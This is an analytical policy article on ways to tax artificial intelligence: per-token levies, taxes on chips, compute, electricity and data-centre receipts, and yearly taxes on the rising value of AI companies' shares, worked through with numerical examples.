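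Irwin and colleagues accept that neither the outside check nor the standard rate works yet, so a government that adopted the plan today would have to inspect the models themselves. They would prefer to keep inspection as a last resort because it exposes trade secrets, and they name three lines of research that might make it unnecessary. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, might show which model wrote the text and how many tokens it used. Statistical methods might estimate the length of hidden reasoning from the question and answer. Trusted execution environments, which are sealed sections of a chip, can certify to outsiders which program ran and might count tokens as the model produces them.

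Sealed chips are probably the most promising method for tax, since a meter inside the machine can produce a count, while an estimate of hidden reasoning can show only that a company's total looks implausible. They would still require some extra computation, and someone would have to persuade companies to install the meter. Critics of Cuban's plan already object that it would expand government tracking.

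### Models without a seller

A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers buys no tokens. Under the Casar bill, it would owe the tax itself if it used the model to cut workforce costs. That test depends on motive, and a careful employer could often avoid meeting it. If the company did owe the tax, it would need a market value for its tokens. Open-weight models are easier to value than private ones because several independent cloud companies may sell the use of the same model, which gives officials a competitive price to use.

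The insurer spends $2m a year on a model in place of its claims staff, which buys about 667 billion tokens at $3 per million. Suppose it switched to a downloaded model whose tokens sell elsewhere for 50 cents per million. The tokens would be worth about $333,000, and a 2% tax on them would be $6,700, compared with a tax of $60,000 on the purchased model. Few companies would buy servers to save $53,000. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would give the insurer a much stronger reason to switch, because it would owe $333,000 on purchased tokens, while nobody outside would see tokens produced in-house.

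A tax authority could ask a large insurer for its server logs, as it asks for other business records, but it could not do this for every firm that runs a model on an office computer. Irwin and colleagues suggest creating an international register of advanced chips and building meters into the chips. The register would help to find large private installations, but it would not list the laptops and phones that run small models. It would also show only that a company owned chips, and Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that officials would need another method to establish which companies use AI as labour.

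**Buying abroad** is less of a problem if the tax follows the customer. Governments could collect it as they collect VAT on imported services, from business customers and from foreign companies that sell to households. A tax on a country's own developers is easier to escape. An American lab that owed 3% on its worldwide sales would be at a disadvantage in Brazil against a Chinese lab that owed nothing. Sen. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026) that taxing AI would slow American development and send it elsewhere. That objection is stronger against a tax on developers than against one that exempts exports and covers imports.

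**Bundling** AI with other software hides its price. The company that added a writing assistant to its $20 office program and raised the price to $22 could claim that the assistant accounts for only 50 cents. Many American states handle the same problem in sales tax by taxing the whole package unless the seller lists the taxable part separately. That rule would tax all $22, even though the product is mostly a word processor. The government can instead tax the company's token purchases if it buys them from an outside lab. If the company runs its own model, the government must either count tokens and apply a market price, as in the Casar bill, or tax an arbitrary share of the $22.

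The developer's own use is the hardest to value, because AI labs write software and build their next models partly with models that are not on sale. Training also uses tokens, but the tax on it would be small next to the cost of training a leading model. At 50 cents per million tokens, a lab would owe $25m for a training run that read 50 trillion. Irwin and colleagues would tax only the tokens that a company sells when people use a model, which leaves out training and a lab's internal work. A lab that stopped selling its best model and used it only to run its own businesses would owe no token tax on it, however profitable those businesses became.

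### The case for taxing use

Countries that host no AI lab have the clearest reason to want a token tax. If $1bn of the example company's $4bn in foreign sales were tokens sold to households in one such country, a 10% surcharge would raise $100m for that country, wherever the company kept its servers, patents or profit. Irwin and colleagues present this as one of the tax's two main advantages, because most countries buy AI from a few rich ones and would otherwise have little to tax. They concede that the United States could threaten tariffs, as it has over digital services taxes, and suggest that groups of countries act together.

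Supporters also see the tax as a way to treat human and machine labour alike. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, describes the price of a token as the "wage paid for machine labor". It reports that Bill Gates and executives of the investment firm Bridgewater want a token tax because employers pay payroll tax on staff but not on AI. Employers can deduct both wages and token charges from their profit, so the difference in tax treatment is payroll tax.

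A token tax set near the payroll tax rate would do little to close that gap, because the tokens cost so much less than the wages. The insurer's $2m of tokens replaced $8m of wages, on which the government had collected $1.22m in payroll tax. Weinberg's surcharge would recover $200,000 of that and Casar's starting rate $60,000. Recovering all of it would take a 61% tax on the tokens, and the rate would have to rise whenever tokens became cheaper. Neither proposal would change the insurer's decision, because it is saving more than $6m a year.

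The surcharge that Irwin and colleagues propose would collect nothing from the insurer, because it exempts business use. They take the exemption from Korinek and Lockwood, who argue in a Brookings article (2026) that taxes on AI should separate final services from productive investment. Whatever its merits for growth, the exemption means that a family would pay the tax on its chatbot subscription while a company that dismissed its staff would not. Irwin and colleagues call their proposal a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the incentive to replace workers, but a tax that exempts employers cannot do that directly.

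### Tokens and value

A million output tokens from a leading model cost $40 whether they contain a merger contract review or fan fiction. The first customer may have saved $5,000 in legal fees and the second nothing, but both would owe the same token tax. Most of the gain from AI may go to its users, as it did at the insurer, and neither the number of tokens nor their price measures that gain.

Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens are a steadier tax base than the arithmetic operations a chip performs. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If engineers later halve the computing required, the website still displaces the same amount of human work and still takes 1,000 tokens, so the token tax stays the same. But engineers also change how many tokens a job takes. A newer agent might use 50,000 tokens to plan the website, test it and correct its own mistakes.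 At a fixed rate per token, the tax would be fifty times higher for a website that might be only slightly better.

To address the worry that a tax would slow the spread of cheap AI, they propose exempting small companies and waiting until AI profits reach "transformative levels". Under this proposal, a government would have to measure AI profit before it could tax tokens.

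## Can chips, computing power or electricity be taxed instead?

A company can redefine a token, but it still needs chips and electricity to produce one. Chips are expensive enough to be worth tracking, and electricity suppliers already meter data centres to bill them. A government could therefore tax these inputs instead of AI's output. However, a company's use of chips and electricity may have little to do with what it earns.

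### Four things to meter

| Base | Who holds the records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, when a company buys them | Sellers and customs officials | Chips that a company designs for itself have no market price |
| Compute in use, in chip-hours or operations | Cloud companies, or the owner's own logs | An hour on a new chip does far more work than an hour on an old one |
| Data-centre receipts | The operator's accounts | A company that uses its own data centre has no receipts |
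| Electricity, in kilowatt-hours (kWh) | The electricity supplier | The meter cannot tell AI from other computing |

A tax on chips would involve few taxpayers, because a handful of companies sell nearly all advanced chips. But suppose one data-centre owner buys a chip from Nvidia for $30,000, while another designs an equally good chip and pays a factory $10,000 to make it. A 10% tax on the purchase would cost the first owner $3,000 and the second $1,000.

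Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants a tax on computing power. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could collect such a tax on rented compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the example company's $15bn of rent covers 7.5 billion chip-hours, and a tax of 10 cents an hour would raise $750m. If a new chip did four times the work in an hour, the tax on the same work would fall by three-quarters.

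Taxing arithmetic operations would avoid that problem, but the operations would be hard to count. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. In real training it runs at less than half its rated speed. Lawmakers would have to decide which figure to use, and only the chip's operator would know how much work the chip had done.

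Electricity is the easiest of the four to measure, because a kilowatt-hour is the same everywhere and the supplier has no reason to understate how much a customer used.

None of these bases follows income closely. If the example company sold the same number of tokens at a price one-third lower, its AI sales would fall by $10bn and its book profit of $6bn would become a loss of $4bn. Its chips, chip-hours and electricity would be unchanged, so a tax on any of them would stay the same.

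### One cent per kilowatt-hour

In May 2026, Sen. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts proposed an excise tax on data centres' energy use. Rep. Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced a bill with a similar tax in August. Her *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (H.R. 10102) would charge 1 cent per kWh and divide the money equally among five federal funds, for conservation, housing, toxic waste, roads and energy technology.

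*Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (2026), from Rep. Andrea Salinas's office, estimates that the tax would raise about $1.76bn a year, "based on current data center electricity use". At 1 cent per kWh, that implies 176 terawatt-hours (TWh). The US Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published the same figure for 2023, so the estimate appears to use three-year-old data. The laboratory expected data centres to use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, which would raise $3.3bn to $5.8bn. Revenue in 2026 would probably be well above $1.76bn, though still under 1% of combined corporate and payroll tax revenue.

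At 1 cent per kWh, the example company would owe $88m on the 8.76 TWh it uses, which is 1.5% of its book profit and 0.3% of its AI sales. It produces about 1.1 million tokens per kWh and sells them for $3.42. To raise the $1.26bn that a 21% tax on book profit would raise, the rate would have to be about 14 cents per kWh, which is more than the 8 or 9 cents American factories pay for the electricity itself.

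The bill does not define AI. It covers any facility that "primarily contains" equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information and can draw more than one megawatt, which includes facilities that store bank records, stream video or mine bitcoin. In the Berkeley figures, servers with AI chips used only about 40 of the 176 TWh in 2023, although their share has risen since. The word "primarily" also excludes some AI computing, because a factory or office tower with a large server room mostly contains other things. A company might also divide one site into several facilities of less than a megawatt each, since the bill does not define "facility".

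It also imposes the tax "on each data center" without specifying whether the owner, the operator or the tenant must pay. A state tax already in force by then shows how much more detail a law needs.

### What Virginia has collected

Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has taxed their electricity use at 1.1 cents per kWh since July 1, 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) imposes the tax for two years. The account holder owes the tax, and the electricity supplier lists it separately on the bill. Facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications are exempt.

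Virginia taxes the electricity a data centre generates for itself at the same rate as the electricity it buys, because taxing only purchased electricity would have given operators a reason to build their own power plants. The operator must report its use every quarter to the state's environmental agency, which checks the figure with the State Corporation Commission, the body that collects the tax. Salinas's bill would also cover on-site power, but leaves the method of measurement to later rules.

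The state's general fund can keep at most $600m a year from the tax. Donnellan (2026), in *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*, calculates that data centres would have to use 54.5 TWh a year to reach this cap, equal to a steady load of 6.23 gigawatts. Revenue above the cap, less administrative costs, goes back to the operators in proportion to what each one paid. If data centres used 70 TWh, they would pay $770m and get back up to $170m, so the rate after refunds would be about 0.86 cents per kilowatt-hour. Above the cap, operators in effect share a fixed bill of $600m, and the state gets no more revenue from the tax as the industry grows.

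The tax collected about $26m in its first two months, against a forecast of about $100m, the commission told a state Senate committee (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*). The $26m corresponds to about 2.4 TWh of electricity, or 14 TWh over a full year. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, estimated that Virginia's data centres used about 34 TWh in 2023, and the state has added more since. Late or missing payments are therefore a more likely explanation than low consumption, perhaps together with sites that fall outside the definition.

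The tax started poorly even though it relies on the simplest meter available. Some of the trouble may come from shared buildings, where one operator holds the electricity account and dozens of companies rent space for their servers. Donnellan expects that these operators will have to review their contracts and metering before they can pass on the tax.

Donnellan also points out that the rate is the same for solar power as for gas, and at peak times as at night. The tax gives operators only a small incentive to save electricity. Cutting a site's load by one megawatt saves about $96,000 of tax a year, on top of roughly $700,000 for the electricity at 8 cents per kWh.

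Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, raises the concern that Virginia could have a stake in more data centres being built, because the tax revenue is helping to reduce health insurance rates for 200,000 Virginians. The cap limits that incentive, at least for the general fund.

### Higher rates in the Nordic countries and Kazakhstan

Northern European governments once attracted data centres by charging them the low electricity tax that factories pay. Donnellan reports that Sweden and Norway have ended this treatment, and that Finland was moving data centres to its general rate in July 2026. Sweden's change, in July 2023, raised the tax from 0.6 to 39.2 öre per kWh, or about 3.7 US cents at the time. At that rate, the tax on a gigawatt of servers running all year would be about $320m, nearly four times the tax under Salinas's bill. Finland's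 low rate was about 0.05 euro cents per kWh and its general rate about 2.24, so the move would add about €192m a year to the tax on the same servers.

Large investors still announced projects in Sweden. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would spend 33.7bn kronor on data centres and AI there, and the Canadian investment company Brookfield said in 2025 that it would spend up to 95bn kronor on an AI centre. They might have spent more under the old rate, but the announcements suggest that an AI data centre can bear a tax of a few cents per kWh where electricity is otherwise cheap.

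Bitcoin miners are much more sensitive to electricity taxes, because electricity is most of their running cost. Norway's government expected to raise only about 150m kroner ($14m) a year from ending its electricity tax discount, which had benefited miners as well as ordinary data centres.

Kazakhstan began taxing cryptocurrency miners' electricity use in January 2022, after many miners had moved there from China in 2021. The rate was 1 tenge (about 0.2 US cents) per kWh, and the tax raised about 3bn tenge ($7m) in its first year, which implies about 3 TWh of taxed use. Since 2023 the rate has depended on what the miner pays for power, and those with the cheapest electricity pay the highest rate. Many miners left or went unregistered, but the tax was probably not the main reason, because the government also cut off their electricity in early 2022 when the grid was short of power.

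### Receipts that a data centre never receives

In August, Sen. Ron Wyden's staff proposed an excise tax on data-centre operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate". A receipts tax tracks income more closely than an electricity tax does, because an operator that charges more pays more tax. Receipts are easy to measure when a cloud company rents out its servers, but harder when a company runs its own models on its own servers, because there is no bill.

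The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff would fill the gap with an estimate. Operators with more than $25bn of data-centre assets, for example, would have to calculate minimum receipts by adding up part of the cost of their buildings and equipment, annual expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup typical of the technology industry. They would then pay tax on the larger of this minimum and their actual receipts.

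The example company has $30bn of servers, so it would qualify. Suppose the servers' cost is counted as one year's depreciation, $6bn, other running costs are $1bn and the markup is 15%. The minimum would then be $8.05bn, and a 3% tax on it would be $242m. The cloud companies that rent another $15bn of compute to the example company would owe $450m on those payments, and would probably try to pass the tax on.

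The estimate depends on how long the chips are expected to last, which is disputed. If the servers were expected to last three years, depreciation would be $10bn and the tax on the company's own data centres would be $380m. Under this tax, the company would have a reason to claim a long life, which would also raise its book profit.

The plan has rules for other ways around the tax. Any data centre that did more than half its work for a company spending at least $2bn a year on data-centre services would also have to use the minimum. The example company spends more than seven times that $2bn threshold. The staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and small local operators that do not sell to the largest cloud companies. For all but the biggest operators, the tax would fall by the share of assets that date from before 2024.

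Services that data centres in space sell to American customers would be taxable, if necessary through a withholding tax on the payments. The staff have not decided how to treat data centres in other countries, which are more immediate competitors.

Lautz and colleagues object that the tax, like a digital services tax, would weigh most on operators with thin margins. The Cato Institute (2026) added a 3% tax to a model of a $1bn data centre built by Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation. The model firm has $220m of revenue and a 15% margin, so the tax would take $6.6m, or 20% of its profit. Walczak estimates that such a data centre, once established, already pays from 24% of its profit in tax in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80% in Santa Clara County, California. Most of this is tax on property, equipment and electricity.

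Those figures show that data centre operators already pay taxes on their inputs. But the model firm might not owe Wyden's tax if it counts as a small local operator. The companies he is targeting often earn their profit from advertising or software that runs in the data centre, so their margin on the building alone is a poor measure of what they can afford to pay.

### A duty on chips, with a large hole in it

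The United States already taxes some advanced chips through a 25% tariff introduced in January 2026 under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The tariff covers a narrow range of chips and exempts those imported for use in American data centres. As a result, $143.2bn of processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). At 25%, the duty on them would have been $35.8bn.

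The tariff works mainly as a charge on sales to China. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, reports that the government stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales, and that December President Trump offered to let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, in return for a 25% share of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The January tariff gets around this by charging the 25% on the chips as imports, since they are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China. The tax base is the chip seller's revenue from one market, which can disappear whenever either government blocks the trade.

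The exemption for data centres may not last. A review that could have removed it was due on July 1, but the government had not published it by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said a broad tariff is planned, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

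A 25% duty on the example company's $30bn of servers would be $7.5bn, more than its book profit. The company would pay this in the year it bought the servers and nothing in years when it bought none, however much its existing servers earned. It could avoid the duty altogether by building in Canada. An electricity tax of 1 cent per kWh would total only $438m over the servers' five-year life, so moving abroad to avoid the duty would save the company about seventeen times as much as moving to avoid the electricity tax.

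The main risk in taxing chips at the border is that investment will move abroad. ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that any tax on compute would have this effect. It notes that AI companies are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico and that the United Arab Emirates wants to be a data-centre hub. The argument is convincing for a 25% duty on servers, but much less so for an electricity tax that adds about 1.5% to the yearly cost of the servers alone. Electricity prices already differ between American states by more than a cent per kWh.

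### States that pay data centres to come

While Congress debates new taxes, more than thirty states exempt data centres from sales tax on the equipment they buy. Virginia lawmakers first expected their exemption to cost about $2.1m a year, but it cost an estimated $1.9bn in the 2025 budget year, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group that has called attention to the lost revenue.

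Donnellan puts the tax saved through the exemption at $1.94bn on $33.2bn of purchases, or 5.8% of the price. The companies reported these figures, which include local taxes. At that rate, the exemption would save the example company $1.75bn on its $30bn of servers. Virginia's electricity tax would take back $96m a year, or $482m over the servers' life. The company would still be about $1.27bn ahead, and it could claim the exemption again when it replaced the servers. Lawmakers kept the exemption in the same budget deal that created the electricity tax.

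Whether the exemption is a waste depends on how many data centres would have come without it. JLARC, the research arm of Virginia's legislature, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the exempted investment would have gone elsewhere. Timothy Bartik, an economist who reviewed about thirty studies of business incentives of all kinds, concluded that incentives change between 2% and 25% of location decisions. If JLARC is right, about $0.2bn of the $1.94bn went to investment that Virginia would have had anyway. At the top of Bartik's range, about $1.5bn did.

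Data centres may respond more to tax exemptions than most businesses do, because equipment makes up most of their cost, they need few local staff, and many states offer them similar terms. But this also means that an exemption mostly moves data centres from one state to another, and a state that repeals its exemption loses projects to states that keep theirs.

JLARC's later study, *Data Centers in Virginia*, found that the economic benefits come mostly from building the centres rather than running them. According to *Addressing Data Center Energy Demand* (2025), a summary by the campaign group Virginia Conservation Network, JLARC ranked the exemption among the top factors in where companies build, but found that it does not pay for itself if one counts only the state's own costs and revenue. In fiscal 2023, five companies received 82% of the exemption's benefit. Another state study of the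 exemption is due in December 2026.

### When the meter slows and the business grows

Any tax on a physical input raises less per unit of output as engineers learn to use less of that input. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that computing in the world's data centres rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. A tax per kWh would have raised almost the same amount in 2018 as in 2010.

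The AI boom ended that stability. In the Berkeley estimates, American data centres used about 58 TWh in 2014 and three times as much in 2023. Demand for AI has so far grown faster than efficiency, so an electricity tax introduced now would probably collect more each year for some time, but its revenue could still grow more slowly than the value AI produces, or even fall. If the example company made ten times as many tokens per kWh and sold five times as many tokens, its electricity use would halve and its tax would drop to $44m.

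A government could raise the tax rate on electricity as efficiency improved, but it would need to measure AI output to know how much to raise it. Tokens and revenue are the obvious measures, and a government that could track either well enough would have little need to tax electricity.

### A brake on automation, or a tax on a useful tool?

Some supporters of taxing compute care more about slowing automation than about raising revenue. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, calls such a tax a "sensible policy lever" for this purpose. Michel quotes his remark to dispute it.

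At the proposed rates, the tax would do little to deter the insurer that replaced 100 claims staff. Its $2m of tokens take about 584,000 kWh to produce, so a tax of 1 cent per kWh would come to $5,840. The insurer would keep its staff only if the model cost more than $8.6m, over four times the present price. A smaller tax could save jobs where AI is only slightly cheaper than a person. If a model does $100 worth of a clerk's work for $95, a 10% tax raises its cost to $104.50 and the clerk keeps the job, while the economy forgoes a saving of just $5. Johnson's argument is most persuasive for jobs like these, because society gains least from automating them.

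However, the tax would also reach computing that replaces no workers. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht lists drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection among the activities it would make more expensive. Albrecht and Michel both treat compute as an input to other products, and under standard tax theory such inputs should not be taxed. Albrecht also asks whether compute should be subsidized, since one company's experience of making or using chips can help others, but he doubts that anyone knows enough to design a subsidy.

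Albrecht also doubts that anyone can define the tax base, as Holtz-Eakin does about taxing AI in general. That is a serious problem for a tax on operations. An electricity tax with a one-megawatt threshold avoids most of it, since no phone or laptop uses nearly that much power, but it treats a bank's servers the same as an AI lab's.

Michel cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion of AI spending next year and notes that even a 100% tax on it would not cover the federal deficit. Few advocates of these taxes aim that high. A 5% tax would raise $70bn, about a sixth of this year's corporate tax revenue, if all that spending were taxable and none of it moved elsewhere. But Anton Korinek, who expects AI to displace many workers, told *The Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money" without much effect.

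ITIF doubts that the government will need the money. It calculates that labour's share of national income, about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Over 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of about 0.1% a year. ITIF also estimates that no more than 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. These figures are based on earlier machines and forecasts, so they are weak evidence about systems that can now do a day's work on their own. They are a better reason to wait and see how wages respond than to rule a tax out.

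The critics' objections apply at different tax rates. A tax of one cent per kWh is too low to slow productivity or drive data centres abroad, but it also raises too little to replace lost payroll tax. A tax high enough to replace that revenue, or to slow automation noticeably, would do the harm that ITIF and Albrecht describe. Albrecht would rather correct the existing tax bias that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson points to, in which a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one with the same revenue and 1,000 machines.

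## Can rising share values be taxed before the shares are sold?

Taxes on tokens, chips and electricity depend on what an AI company sells or uses, so they capture little of the example company's largest gain, the $300bn rise in the value of its shares. US individuals own $120bn of that gain. A 20% tax on their portion would raise $24bn, about nineteen times what a 21% tax on the company's book profit would raise. US law already taxes rich investors at roughly 20% on gains from shares they have held for more than a year, but only when they sell.

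### How a gain escapes

Investors benefit financially from delaying tax until they sell their shares. Suppose an investor puts $1m into shares that rise by 8% a year, and gains are taxed at 20%.

| When the investor pays the tax | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|
| Every year, as the shares rise | $6.4m |
| Once, on selling after 30 years | $8.3m |
| Never, because the investor dies without selling | $10.1m |

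The investor who pays the tax once, at the end, earns 7.3% a year after tax, so the delay cuts the effective tax rate from 20% to about 9%. Delay also affects which shares investors sell. The Tax Foundation's *Looking Back on Taxation of Capital Gains* describes a lock-in effect, in which tax reasons alone lead investors to keep shares that have risen, while they sell those that have fallen so that they can deduct the loss.

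In the last row, the tax disappears because US law resets an asset's cost to its market value when the owner dies. If a founder dies holding shares that cost almost nothing and are now worth $10bn, the heirs can sell them the next day and owe no income tax on the gain. The estate may owe a separate 40% tax on the value it passes on above $15m, though trusts and lifetime gifts often reduce that tax. Canada treats death as a sale and taxes the gain then.

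Borrowing lets an owner spend money without selling shares. To spend $20m without borrowing, the founder would have to sell $25m of shares and pay $5m of tax. Suppose the founder instead borrows the $20m at 5%, adds the interest to the debt, and dies ten years later. If the shares have also risen by 5% a year, the $25m holding is worth $40.7m and the debt is $32.6m. The heirs sell the shares, repay the loan and keep $8.1m, which is the unpaid $5m of tax plus ten years' growth.

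The law professors Edward Fox and Zachary Liscow estimate that the richest 1% of Americans borrow only 1% to 2% of their economic income in a typical year. Most of them already take in more cash than they spend. A tax on loans against shares would therefore miss most of the untaxed gains. Ending the reset at death, one of the options that Gordon and Patel list for taxing capital more effectively, would tax more of those gains, and nobody would have to value a company until one of its owners died.

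### Taxing the rise every year

Under a yearly tax, the owner pays tax on the increase in the shares' value between the start and end of the year. The next year's calculation starts from the new value, so no gain is taxed twice. Wamhoff and colleagues describe a bill by Sen. Ron Wyden that would apply this method to the traded shares of very rich people. Owners of assets that are harder to appraise could still wait until a sale to pay the tax, but would then pay extra to cancel the benefit of waiting.

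The main difficulty is how to treat losses when share values fall again. In the example, the company's American owners pay $24bn on the year's rise. If the company falls back to $400bn the next year, they lose their whole $120bn gain, and a tax that treats gains and losses alike must return the $24bn. The refunds would come due after a market crash, when other tax revenue is also falling. If the government instead lets owners carry the loss forward and the shares take ten years to recover, the credit is worth only about $14.7bn today at a 5% discount rate. If the shares never recover, the owners have paid $24bn in tax on a gain they have since lost.

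The measuring date also matters when a company's value changes as quickly as Anthropic's, which rose by about a third in a week. An average price over the last month or two of the year would be harder to manipulate than a single day's price and would depend less on luck.

### A minimum tax on the very rich

President Biden's budgets proposed a narrower version, limited to people worth more than $100m, which Congress did not pass. They would have owed at least 25% of their taxable income and unrealised gains combined. Anything they paid on top of their ordinary tax to reach that minimum would have counted as an advance on the tax due when they later sold.

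In its first year, this tax would have applied to all the gains an owner had built up. Suppose a founder owns a tenth of the example company, has no other income, and paid almost nothing for the shares. The gain is the full $70bn, and the tax is $17.5bn, payable in nine yearly instalments of $1.94bn. If the company's value then falls back to $400bn, the founder's gain shrinks to $40bn and the total tax to $10bn. The government takes $7.5bn off the remaining instalments and does not have to pay a refund.

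Spreading the payments therefore solves much of the refund problem, and the tax authority has to check only some thousands of households. But the threshold shrinks the tax base by $12bn for every tenth of the $120bn gain that belongs to people below it.

### An interest charge at sale

A third design collects the tax at sale, with interest for the delay. Suppose an owner sells shares for $10m after ten years, having paid almost nothing for them. The government could assume the shares gained $1m a year, calculate 20% tax on each year's gain, and add 4% annual interest on that tax until the sale. The total is about $2.4m, compared with $2m under a plain tax at sale.

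But the gain may not have built up evenly. If it all came in the last year, the owner has paid interest on a delay that never happened. Auerbach (1991), in *Retrospective Capital Gains Taxation*, found a formula that does not depend on when the gain arose. If the tax rate is *t*, the safe interest rate is *i* and the owner has held the shares for *n* years, the tax as a share of the sale price is

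1 − [(1 + (1 − *t*)*i*) / (1 + *i*)]^*n*

The formula treats the sale price as if the shares had grown at the safe interest rate all along. With a 20% tax rate, a 4% interest rate and shares held for ten years, the tax is 7.4% of the sale price. Each further year adds as much tax as the owner would have paid by selling and buying safe bonds, so the owner no longer has a tax reason to delay selling.

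The tax formula does not depend on the purchase price, which is a serious weakness when gains are as large as AI's. The founder who sells for $10m owes $743,000, much less than under a plain tax at sale. Someone who bought the same shares for $12m and lost $2m owes the same amount. *Retrospective Capital Gains Taxation in the Real World* (2009) proves that the formula matches a yearly tax from the standpoint of investors who don't yet know how an investment will turn out. Once the outcome is known, people with huge gains have paid a lower effective rate, and people with losses a higher one.

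If the example company's American owners sold their $280bn of shares after one year, the formula would collect $2.2bn from them instead of $24bn. It taxes the safe return and leaves most of the rent untaxed, the reverse of what Korinek and Lockwood recommend. For AI fortunes, the cruder charge on the actual gain works better, even though it relies on a guess about when the gain arose.

### What is a private AI company worth?

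A charge at sale can use the price the buyer paid. The other two designs need a share value every year, but until late 2026 shares in the leading American AI labs had no stock-market price.

The usual evidence of a company's value is its latest funding round. The reported figure can be too high, because the investors normally receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before the ordinary shareholders get anything. Suppose investors pay $10bn for a tenth of a company, and newspapers report that it is worth $100bn. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance that the company ends up selling for only $10bn, and that otherwise it will be worth $100bn. The investors get $10bn either way, so the price they paid is fair. The founders and staff, who own the other nine-tenths, get nothing in the first case and $90bn in the second, which is worth $72bn on average. The whole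 company is therefore worth $82bn, and an ordinary share is worth 20% less than a preferred one.

Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, two finance professors, applied this reasoning to 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1bn and found that the valuations were on average 48% too high. An owner who claims a 30% discount from the reported value may therefore be telling the truth. But the effect of the discount depends on when the owner claims it, which is a problem for the tax authority.

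| Discount claimed on the example company | Opening value | Closing value | Measured gain | 20% tax on US individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400bn | $700bn | $300bn | $24bn |
| 30% in both years | $280bn | $490bn | $210bn | $16.8bn |
| 30% at the year-end only | $400bn | $490bn | $90bn | $7.2bn |

Requiring owners to use the same valuation method every year would prevent the last result, unless something about the shares had really changed. Owners can arrange such changes, for example by moving their shares into a family partnership that restricts sales, which lowers the shares' appraised value. American families have long used these partnerships to reduce estate tax. The discount delays the tax on part of the gain until the owner sells at full price. Under the present rules, that part is never taxed if the owner dies before selling.

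Sales of existing shares provide some further evidence of value. Large private labs occasionally let employees sell to outside investors, but the company usually chooses the buyers, sets the price and limits the amount. A stock-market listing gives a daily price, although in Anthropic's case the newly issued shares were only about 8% of the company. Founders and staff typically cannot sell for about six months after a listing, and a yearly tax could fall due during that time. Listing would also make any earlier valuation discount taxable at once. If owners had valued the example company at $490bn and it listed at $700bn, they would have a taxable gain of $210bn even though the business had not changed that year. Some companies would probably delay listing for that reason.

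Countries that tax wealth have run into the same problem. Norway values shares in an unlisted company mainly from the tax value of its assets, leaving out goodwill. If the example company were private, its $24bn of servers might make up almost all of its value under this method. Zurich used to value start-ups at the price investors had paid, but in 2016, after founders protested, it began valuing young companies by their net assets. Officials can check these asset-based values, but they leave out most of what investors are paying for.

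### Paying without selling

A founder who owned a tenth of the example company throughout the year has gained $30bn and owes $6bn under a 20% yearly tax. If the founder has no other money, they must sell 8.6% of their holding to pay it. American owners together would have to sell up to $24bn of shares, about 3.4% of the company. Sales of that size are manageable for a listed company but could be impossible for a private one.

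The sales would also reduce founders' control. If the shares rose by 8% a year and a founder sold enough each year to pay the tax, a 10% stake would fall to about 7.4% after twenty years. Founders tend to see this as a forced loss of their company. People who want AI companies under less personal control might see it as an advantage.

The problem for employees with shares in a private lab is finding the cash to pay the tax. Someone on a $200,000 salary whose shares rose by $2m would owe $400,000. A high wealth threshold exempts most of these employees, and the government can offer the rest a deferral election, which lets them pay later with interest.

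The interest rate is hard to set. If the founder defers the $6bn for ten years at 5%, the bill grows to $9.8bn. If the shares rise by 8% a year, the $6bn of shares that the founder kept grows to $13bn, so almost every owner who expects such growth will defer. A rate close to the expected return would remove that advantage, but it would also penalise people who cannot sell. Biden's plan would have let owners with few traded assets leave their private holdings out of the tax until a sale, for an extra charge of up to 10% of the gain. Governments could also accept payment in shares.

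### Why the Dutch gave up

The Netherlands nearly introduced a yearly tax on ordinary investors' unrealised gains. Its tax on savings and investments, known as box 3, used to assume a fixed rate of return. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that this breached European human rights law, partly because people owed tax even when they had lost money. The government then proposed to tax each person's actual return every year, including gains on unsold shares. The lower house approved the plan in February 2026, to start in 2028, according to KPMG's *Netherlands* (2026).

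The rate was 36%, and the first €1,800 of income was exempt. A person whose shares rose from €100,000 to €120,000 would have owed €6,552. If the shares fell back the next year, the person could have used the loss only against future gains. Meijburg's *Status of new box 3 regime after plenary debate* (2026) explains that the government was willing to add a one-year refund, but the tax authority could not handle it until 2029.

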